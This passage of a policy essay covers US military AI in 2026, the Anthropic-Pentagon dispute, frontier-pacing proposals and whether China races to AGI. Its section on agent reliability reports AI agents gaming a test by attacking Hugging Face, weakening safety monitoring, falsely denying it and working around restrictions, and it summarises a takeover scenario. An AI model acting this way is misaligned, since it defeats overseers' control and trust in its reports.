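The department has meanwhile been reducing its capacity to test. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the department's proposed 2027 budget cut funding by two-thirds for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Steckler adds that the Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025 and abolished its notoriously slow process for deciding what a new weapon must be able to do. He thinks the process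 did at least make clear what the armed forces needed. Without it, and under pressure to buy quickly, officials may skip steps such as examining a supplier's technical data.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, annotated its first major update in *Noteworthy* (2023). The directive defines autonomous weapons and, with some exceptions, requires proposals to develop them to go through a demanding review by senior officials. It also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that Liang notes has never had a clear definition. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human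 in the loop", although many people think it does.

On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned contractors that the update might radically change the American approach to AI in war. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published update.

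An annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, and it could make the rules stricter or looser. Trump did not order Hegseth to weaken human control. In the same memorandum he told agencies to ensure their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and he gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to propose standard testing methods. Kane and Chaudhry object that he neither put one office in charge of ensuring this nor directed money to it. Trump set deadlines for both faster adoption and testing, but Hegseth had already built an organisation to remove barriers, and nobody had built a comparable one to evaluate models.

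The directive also leaves a gap, because it covers weapons that select and attack targets themselves, while today's most important military AI recommends targets to people, who then order the attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. On either view, a rule about the final decision does little if software has already narrowed down which buildings the officer will consider.

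### The limits before Congress

Both houses of Congress have considered putting limits on military AI into the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft in June. By Liang's account, the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The department would also collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would ban using AI to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

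The draft is less restrictive than this list suggests. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text still does not describe in detail what human judgment would look like. The committee also assigned the job of checking that these systems work to the test office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds.

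The House committee's version would address the gap in the directive by extending limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A House subcommittee's text, which the House Armed Services Committee published, includes both a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to include strong limits in the final act.

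A statute would matter mainly because the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic was the only company whose frontier models the Pentagon had cleared for its most secret networks. Hegseth's strategy required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said in February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he did not rule them out for the future. Pentagon officials answered that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the armed forces do. Late that month, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

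On May 1 the department raised the number of companies with access to those networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry observe that it did not expand its model-evaluation staff or facilities to match. According to Steckler, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the guardrails that Anthropic had demanded, and both faced criticism and resignations from their employees. In June Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company could switch off or degrade an AI system that soldiers depend on. He also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, as far as the law allows.

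The Pentagon had a good argument about authority. An army cannot safely rely on a tool that its maker might disable during a war, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability, and "any lawful use" does not address it, because a model can perform a lawful task badly.

The dispute also showed that one cautious company can do little when others will take its place. Anthropic lost a privileged position by refusing, and its competitors' models were added to the same networks.

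### Targeting in Operation Epic Fury

In the war against Iran that began on February 28, American forces used Anthropic's model Claude inside Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the two to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States carried out about 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

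An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, cited by Steckler, said staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day without AI. The official said computer vision, which finds objects in images, raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

The average was about 340 strikes a day, so the system could process almost fifteen times as many targets as American forces attacked. Something other than the supply of targets must have limited the campaign, perhaps aircraft, munitions or the time people needed to review the list. The review is the part that matters for safety. If 50 analysts were on duty around the clock and processed 100 targets a day, they could spend 12 hours of work on each one. At 5,000 a day they would have about 14 minutes. (The number of analysts is invented, but the ratio would be the same for any number.)

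On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said well over a hundred people died, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry blamed American forces, who had used outdated information about the site.

Central Command was using Maven and Claude to choose and rank targets that day. Some critics allege that AI put the school on the list, and others that the speed of the process kept people from noticing the error. The use of AI in the campaign does not prove either allegation, because a human analyst with the same outdated data could have made the same mistake. The allegation about speed is harder to rule out, since it depends on how long anyone spent checking that building.

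Steckler doubts that faster targeting changed the outcome of the war. He compares the war to Vietnam, where the United States flew hundreds of thousands of attack sorties, but the number flown was a notoriously poor measure of success. Officials who track AI projects by speed and usage, as Hegseth ordered, could repeat that mistake.

### How reliable AI agents were in 2026

Several of Hegseth's projects depend on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies that build them had serious trouble controlling them that year. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how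 OpenAI scored the test.

In October, ABC News reported two more recent cases in which OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal, but it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

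None of these agents controlled a weapon, and the companies found the cases among an enormous number of ordinary tasks. But an agent that treats restrictions as obstacles would be dangerous in a battle-management system, where the restrictions include the rules on whom to attack. If the developers could not predict this behaviour, a military office with 30 days to deploy a new model probably could not either.

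### The costs of waiting

Delaying a system to test it can also do harm. A soldier under drone attack today cannot use a perfect defence that arrives in three years. An imperfect AI system should be compared with whatever the soldier would otherwise have, which is also imperfect. Trump's memorandum adds that AI can make attacks more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. That could be true even if AI sometimes fails badly, as long as people without it fail more often.

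Delay might also weaken deterrence, since a rival that saw American forces falling behind might be more willing to attack, for instance over Taiwan. Steckler warns that the United States could not make the necessary changes after a major war began, because it would need new factories, supply chains and training as well as new software.

The American armed forces can waste time. The Army, for example, began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and did not settle on the final version until 2025. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the rush to field military AI, say that many of the rules the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago.

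Fielding a system quickly can also work well. The small company SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to build LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, and American forces were using it in combat against Iran less than a year later. Its engineers could move quickly partly because they had copied the Iranian Shahed, a drone that had already proved effective in Ukraine and the Middle East.

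The case for speed is therefore strongest for systems that resemble something already proven, or that people can easily check and switch off. It is much weaker for a weapon that chooses human targets by itself, and weakest where one failure could start a war. Hegseth's rule does not distinguish between these cases.

### Why orders alone do not produce autonomous forces

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his main example.

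| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Software that recognises objects performs about 30 percent worse on the small computers a drone can carry than in the laboratory |
| Cultural inertia | Decades of military superiority have left settled habits |
| Bureaucracy | Weapons programmes can take twenty years, while AI changes within weeks |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone |
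| Industry | One manufacturer puts the cost of American drones at 100 times that of drones built where Chinese parts are allowed |
| Testing and evaluation | Tests take up 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft |
| Integration | Forces need new doctrine, training and supply chains to use the drones well |
| Oversight | Commanders must remain accountable for the use of force |

Steckler thinks a large war would give leaders the will to overcome most of these obstacles, but not all. An order from Washington can't make a small chip recognise a camouflaged tank or create a battery industry in a year.

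The department's record supports him. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it missed its July deadline for demonstrating the seven projects and made no statement about their progress. Replicator, an earlier programme for fielding large numbers of drones, also produced fewer than its planners wanted. Most drones in Ukraine still depend on a human pilot. Even Waymo's driverless cars, which carry far larger computers and stay on approved roads, sometimes need help from remote staff.

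These obstacles are somewhat reassuring, since the Pentagon cannot field an army of untested robots just because Hegseth wants one. But an official can waive a test in an afternoon, while a factory takes years to build. Pressure for speed could therefore lead officials to drop safeguards long before many weapons are built, and dropping them would save little time if production was the real bottleneck.

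Steckler recommends modernising testing and oversight and warns against eliminating them. He wants the Pentagon to invest in test sites and in teams that try to make systems fail, while accepting more risk in manufacturing and experiments. That seems a better choice of where to take risks than Hegseth's, because it is better to lose money on a failed prototype than to risk lives on a weapon that may fail in the field.

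### Where the pressure comes from

The belief that AGI will give one state a decisive advantage could explain this hurry, because a government that expected AGI soon might want its forces ready to use it the moment it arrived. The documents contain little support for that belief.

Hegseth uses the language of racing throughout his strategy, but he never mentions AGI or names China. He expects military AI to be "a race for the foreseeable future", and he proposes constant small updates across the whole department, which would suit a long competition over adoption. Someone who expected a single breakthrough to decide the race would probably worry less about whether every office had the latest model.

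Trump came closer to the belief in June, when he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". "Decisive" and "enduring" describe much of what people mean by a decisive strategic advantage. But he did not mention AGI, and most of what he ordered concerned purchasing, hiring, security and access to computers. His other reasons were ordinary: that previous administrations had made adoption too slow, that agencies depended too much on single suppliers, and that rivals were fielding autonomous systems with little human oversight.

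The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The committee is to write policy on how to evaluate and govern advanced AI, including AGI, and how to reduce its risks. So where the act mentions AGI, Congress was asking for caution at least as much as speed.

The war in Ukraine is a more visible influence, and Steckler explains why it pushes armies towards autonomy. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot and block its GPS signal. A drone that navigates and makes decisions on its own is much less vulnerable. Some units in Ukraine have solved the same problem by connecting drone and pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, but autonomy is still attractive because it also reduces the need for skilled pilots. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, and no army could easily train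 enough pilots to fly many times that number.

Hegseth appealed to this kind of lesson on September 30, when he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it would be the country's twelfth combatant command. Hegseth named the project to create the command after Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in heavy armour in 1415. Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth did not mention that France eventually won the Hundred Years' War.

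The project's leaders set deadlines in a memorandum of November 30. They want to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command partly operational by October 1. Creating it requires legislation, but they wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. They describe its mission as building cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers and winning the "cost exchange", by making the enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon costs. None of this depends on AGI, and drones this cheap may not be very intelligent.

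The Senate Armed Services Committee had already backed a robotics command in its June draft. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, says the bill would make the head of that command the main authority for operational tests of autonomous systems. The officer responsible for getting drones to the troops quickly would then also decide whether they were ready.

| Document from 2026 | Main reasons officials give for moving faster |
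|---|---|
| Hegseth's AI strategy, January | Keeping the American lead in a continuing race over military AI |
| Trump's memorandum, June | A "decisive and enduring" advantage, and slow adoption in the past |
| Counter-drone directive, October | A fast-moving threat from drones |
| Senate spending statement, November | Hostile states that cooperate, slow procurement and neglected lessons of recent wars |
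| Autonomous Warfare Command memorandum, November | The need for cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers |

Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force on the reason for the October directive. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives the Senate's reasons.

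Officials are less likely to write down commercial motives, but companies and investors have considerable money at stake. Steckler reports that annual venture investment in defence technology rose from $7 billion a decade ago to nearly $50 billion in 2025, and that the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme offers more than $1 billion in contracts. Investors need the armed forces to buy soon, and some have made large claims about AI. Schmidt, who has invested in military drones, compares its effect on war to that of nuclear weapons. Hegseth's 30-day rule also favours companies that release new models often.

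This explanation does not fully account for the dispute with Anthropic, in which the government wanted fewer restrictions than the company did and was willing to lose it as a supplier to get them. Companies probably influence what the Pentagon buys and how urgent the purchase seems, but Hegseth did not need them to persuade him that restrictions were a hindrance.

The documents suggest that ordinary military competition and the lessons of recent wars are the main pressures to field military AI, and that commercial interest adds to them. Belief in a decisive AGI advantage seems to contribute less. Its role might be larger than the public texts show, since Hegseth and Trump both provided for classified annexes. It may also contribute indirectly, because Hegseth began his strategy by quoting Trump's policy of "global AI dominance", a phrase shaped partly by years of argument about who will reach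 AGI first.

If this is right, persuading leaders that AGI would not be decisive would do little to slow the fielding of military AI, because they would still face drones, rivals and impatient suppliers. The belief could matter more later, because a government that came to expect AGI within a year would already have a board with the power to waive tests and officials who had learned to see testing as an obstacle.

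## Whether a lead gives room for caution

People who want the United States to race have a good answer to the charge that racing makes AI less safe. They argue that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down when the work becomes dangerous, while one level with its rival would risk falling behind. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this argument, since a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes more precautions the further ahead it is. If close races cause most of the recklessness, a great effort early on to build a lead could make the last stage safer.

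In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should have a lead of a year or two, so that it could give up part of it to work on alignment during an intelligence explosion. A lead of a month or two would leave no such margin. He worried so much about Chinese spies partly because a theft just before the explosion would wipe out the time for safety as well as the military advantage.

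The same choice decides the outcome of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its research in 2027. A Chinese company is about two months behind, helped by a model that spies stole from OpenBrain. In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model is working against them. A memo about the evidence leaks in October, and a committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using the model.

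In one ending, the committee carries on with quick fixes because it fears losing to China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it shuts the model down, returns to an older one and trains successors whose reasoning people can read. The government also gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, because a two-month lead is so small. Humanity survives, although a small group ends up with enormous power. The story illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it, because the writers decided how long the repairs would take.

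### Amodei's version

In May 2026, Anthropic published a paper on how the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must also slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

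He thought an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. In his view, the same delay would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a leader should keep its lead until it has dangerous models to examine, and slow down then.

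Amodei hoped to slow AI down without giving up the American lead. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei said in November that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

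That is a modest form of the argument. In the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei denied that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wants to show that careful practices are possible so that competitors will copy them.

Scott Alexander has defended something closer to the plan that Amodei disowns. As the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, companies that care about alignment would extend their lead as far as they could and pause together just before AI became dangerous. They would then make one system as safe as possible and release it just before the others caught up. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says he would much rather have a pause that every government accepts. Vitalik objects that Alexander's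 plan is in practice the same as openly trying to dominate. Any company or country that considers itself the responsible one could adopt it, and they can't all be far ahead.

### What the argument requires

A leader has to know how far ahead it is to judge how long it can safely pause. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States paused for nine months, it would stay ahead if its lead was twelve months but fall behind if it was six. A leader that took Kuiken's advice and assumed that China might be further along than anyone knew would never feel safe enough to stop.

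The lead also has to be long enough for the safety work. Amodei estimates that this work would take a year or two. If he is right, the lead in Anthropic's paper would just about cover it, but the United States might have little or no lead left at the end. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the work would take much longer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helped with the research. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

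A lead might also come too late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A lead that the United States secured only in 2028 would then be of little use when it was most needed.

A lead gives room for caution only if rivals cannot steal it while the leader pauses. A pause gives spies more time, and more to steal if research continues. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that methods a company has discovered but not yet used can leak and speed up its competitors.

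Finally, the leader has to use its lead to slow down, which is harder for a country than for a company. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic stopped for a year, another American company would probably reach the dangerous stage first, and the pause would add little safety. The United States can use its lead over China this way only if its companies slow down together. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

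### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

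The delay does not affect models already on sale. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on model capabilities to alignment and related work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei would like a law to set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days at first.

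Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months, and perhaps half of Anthropic's lead over an American competitor, if it has such a lead. Anthropic uses part of that time to prevent theft, and so to protect the rest of its lead.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if Anthropic let them publish what they found.

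### How six weeks becomes a few days

Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate does not cover the transfer of staff.

The effect is so small mainly because research continues during the delay. The model that Anthropic starts in January can use all the better training methods that people and existing AI systems find in those six weeks, so it should be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November. Larsen and colleagues describe this catching up in their analysis of an OpenAI proposal to limit pretraining across the industry, where a company that dropped the limit could return close to its earlier trend. They also find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn them into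 superhuman AI researchers.

Anthropic does lose the help that its next model would have given its researchers during those weeks. If the new model would make research 6 percent faster, working without it for 42 days would postpone everything that follows by a little over two days. If it would make research 50 percent faster, the same 42 days would postpone everything by two weeks. (Both percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out the other effects in the AI Futures model.) A pause of fixed length therefore delays later work more once each new model greatly speeds up the work on the next.

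Delaying every new model has a larger effect than delaying only one. The table compares the AI Futures Project's estimates, assuming that companies keep to each waiting period throughout take-off.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
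| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

The last estimate comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), who propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies use the rest of their computing power for customers, safety research and other purposes. They think even a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37 days. During each wait, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

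These figures all depend on a model of events that have never happened, and Lifland says the uncertainty is large. But even if 2 to 3 days is too low by a factor of five, Anthropic's delay is far short of the year or two that Amodei wanted. He didn't claim otherwise, and the weeks of delay may still be valuable if they produce a better-aligned model or prevent a rival from getting its weights. The delay shows that one leading company will give up a little of its lead when the sacrifice is small.

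### Getting ahead speeds up everyone else

A country can't gain a lead without affecting its rivals. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's effort draws other companies into a race for superintelligence. Those companies see what is possible, copy what they can and raise more money.

A leader that hurries to widen its lead could also speed up its rival. Suppose the leader would reach a dangerous level of AI in 36 months and its rival in 42. The leader could stop for six months at that point without falling behind. If it hurries, it might get there in 24 months and cause its rival to get there in 36. The leader could then stop for twelve months, but the rival would reach the dangerous level six months earlier than it otherwise would have.

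Whether this is a good trade-off depends on when safety work is most useful. If Amodei's comparison with bacteria is right, twelve months with the dangerous model at hand could easily be more useful than the time lost beforehand. But governments also need time to write laws and companies need time to repair vulnerable software, and for much of this work an early month is as useful as a late one. The trade-off is also much worse if the leader reaches the dangerous stage and doesn't stop.

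Amodei's best reply is that a country can lengthen its lead by holding its rivals back. He wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it slows its own companies. This avoids speeding up AI development at home, provided the government does slow those companies.

### Why a leader might not stop

The belief in a decisive advantage makes a lead seem valuable and makes it hard to give up. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months could be decisive. Suppose an American president agrees and insists on staying at least six months ahead of China. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, the president could spend between zero and six months on safety. A lead of 24 months would allow 18 months for safety, but only if the president trusted the estimate of the lead.

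Armstrong and colleagues' formula has the same implication, since a leader with more enmity needs a larger lead to be equally careful. An intelligence explosion would make the leader more reluctant to stop, because each month of stopping would give up far more progress, just when stopping matters most. The Cold War precedent is also discouraging, since the United States kept buying missiles after its officials learned that it was well ahead of the Soviet Union.

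Amodei's position shows how the belief limits caution. He rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that Anthropic won't adopt even the 60- to 90-day wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

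A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with rough odds. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and only 60 percent when another company does, the commenter argues, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds that caution costs money, so companies need a lead and some market power to afford it. He expects that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.) The commenter's odds depend heavily on each company's opinion of itself, and if two rivals each believe they are the safer one, both will conclude that they should hurry.

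But a leader has options between racing and giving up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would choose how much of its lead to risk. He admits that such a pause isn't strictly easier to get than an unconditional one, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. A government that believed the winner would take everything would probably read the same evidence as a reason to resume.

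## Whether China is racing, and whether American beliefs make it race

Amodei and others who want the United States to keep its lead worry that China would use an American pause to get ahead. China probably would if it is racing to AGI, but this is less clear if it mainly wants AI in its factories, hospitals and armed forces. Most of the evidence up to December 2026 suggests that China puts these practical uses first, though AGI seems to matter more to Beijing than it used to.

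### What would count as evidence

A government racing to AGI would probably concentrate money and chips on the one or two laboratories that train the largest models. It would set targets for building AGI as well as for using AI, and it would stop its companies from giving away their best models. Its leaders might describe AGI as a prize that only one country can win, and its military writers would discuss what AGI could do to an enemy's nuclear forces. A government could hide some of this, particularly the money, but it would struggle to hide a sudden change in what its best-known companies publish.

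China's total spending on AI is a poor guide to whether it is racing. A project as large as the Manhattan Project, relative to the economy, would cost China roughly $75 billion a year today. The Chinese state may well spend that much on chips, data centres and robots together, because it wants a large AI industry whether or not it is racing. A single large project to build AGI would be better evidence of a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that there was no sign of major investment in one.

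### The case that China is racing

AGI appears in Chinese plans. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, told officials to attach importance to it and to guard against risks. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes earlier local initiatives, which Beijing and other provinces began in 2020. It argues that the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 tied national targets to AGI. On this account, the Party wants breakthroughs at the frontier so that it controls general intelligence for itself, wants AI used throughout the economy, and expects each aim to help the other.

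The wording of the plans makes it hard to judge whether China is racing. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot, so a city that promises to develop it may be promising something modest. The best-known targets in the AI+ plan are for adoption. The government wants use of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

Some Chinese executives talk much like American ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's destination was AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and only the beginning. He expected AI to learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them, which is close to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions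 in an industry that mostly competes on other things. These exceptions matter because their companies build some of China's best models, though Wu also had a commercial interest in promoting AGI because Alibaba sells computing services.

China's armed forces speak of racing more freely. In November 2026 Zhang Xicheng wrote in the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, that preparing for "intelligentised" war was like a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first. He urged the army to compete with its opponents for time, opportunity and priority, and warned that a force that fell even slightly behind would rarely get another chance to overtake.

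This clearly states a belief in a first-mover advantage, and an American official could easily quote it as proof of a race. But Zhang was writing about drones, sensors and quantum technology, and he did not mention AGI. He complained that some units with new equipment still planned by old habits, and he wanted them to try new methods in realistic exercises. His commentary is urgent, like Hegseth's memorandum, though Zhang appears more patient about testing.

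Even if China is not racing now, it could start quickly. Stalin had only a small atomic project until the United States bombed Hiroshima, and he ordered a crash programme within weeks. If an American laboratory showed that AI could take over its own research, Chinese leaders might react the same way, and they already have strong companies to direct.

In September 2026 the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, promoted an article by Chen Kaihua on how AI is changing scientific research, and raised the question of what this could do for China's "asymmetric" effort to catch up with and overtake other powers. This shows that people at an influential journal expect AI to change how countries compete in research. Chen's subject is science in general, though, so we can't conclude from it that the Party expects an intelligence explosion.

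### The case that China puts adoption first

The main message of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI was to be self-reliant and "application-oriented", according to *China's AI Strategy*, from the American Enterprise Institute. The economic reason, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke explain, is that China's leaders want to move the economy away from low-cost exports, and AI can help with that long before anyone builds AGI. They also found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought today's methods promising but probably inadequate. They wrote before METR measured faster progress at Anthropic, so some of those advisers may have changed their minds.

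Many Chinese researchers expect to reach AGI through AI in robots and drones. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese support for this work, partly for commercial reasons and partly as a path to AGI. People who favour this path tend to doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, according to the journal *American Affairs*, and their idea now appears in China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan. Another view, perhaps the most influential in practice according to the journal, is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

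Both views make a decisive lead less plausible. Electricity did not give any one country such a lead. A robot that learns from the physical world can learn only as fast as physical events happen, so its makers have less reason to expect one laboratory to get far ahead of all the others in a few months.

Brookings describes China as running several races at once, in efficiency, in adoption and in building AI into physical products. It attributes this to official policy and the limits that Chinese companies face, above all their shortage of computing power. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan explained that many of their models save computation by using only some of their parameters for each piece of text. He also noted that DeepSeek had developed a less computationally demanding version of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a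 text, and that its competitor Z.ai had adopted it. These methods make AI cheap enough to use widely, but they would also help a laboratory with few chips to approach AGI.

The best evidence against a Chinese race to AGI is that Chinese companies let anyone download their leading models. Zhou Li pointed out in a September 2026 essay that Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) had all published the full weights of their leading models that summer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent evaluation. A government that expected the best AI to determine which state dominates the world would hardly let foreigners download models this good. Openness does suit companies that are behind, though, because it wins them users and they have fewer secrets to lose. If Beijing ordered these companies to stop publishing weights, that would be one of the clearest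 warnings that its aims had changed.

In August 2026, a CNAS report considered four interpretations of what China is doing about AGI and concluded that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" of Chinese AI as it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

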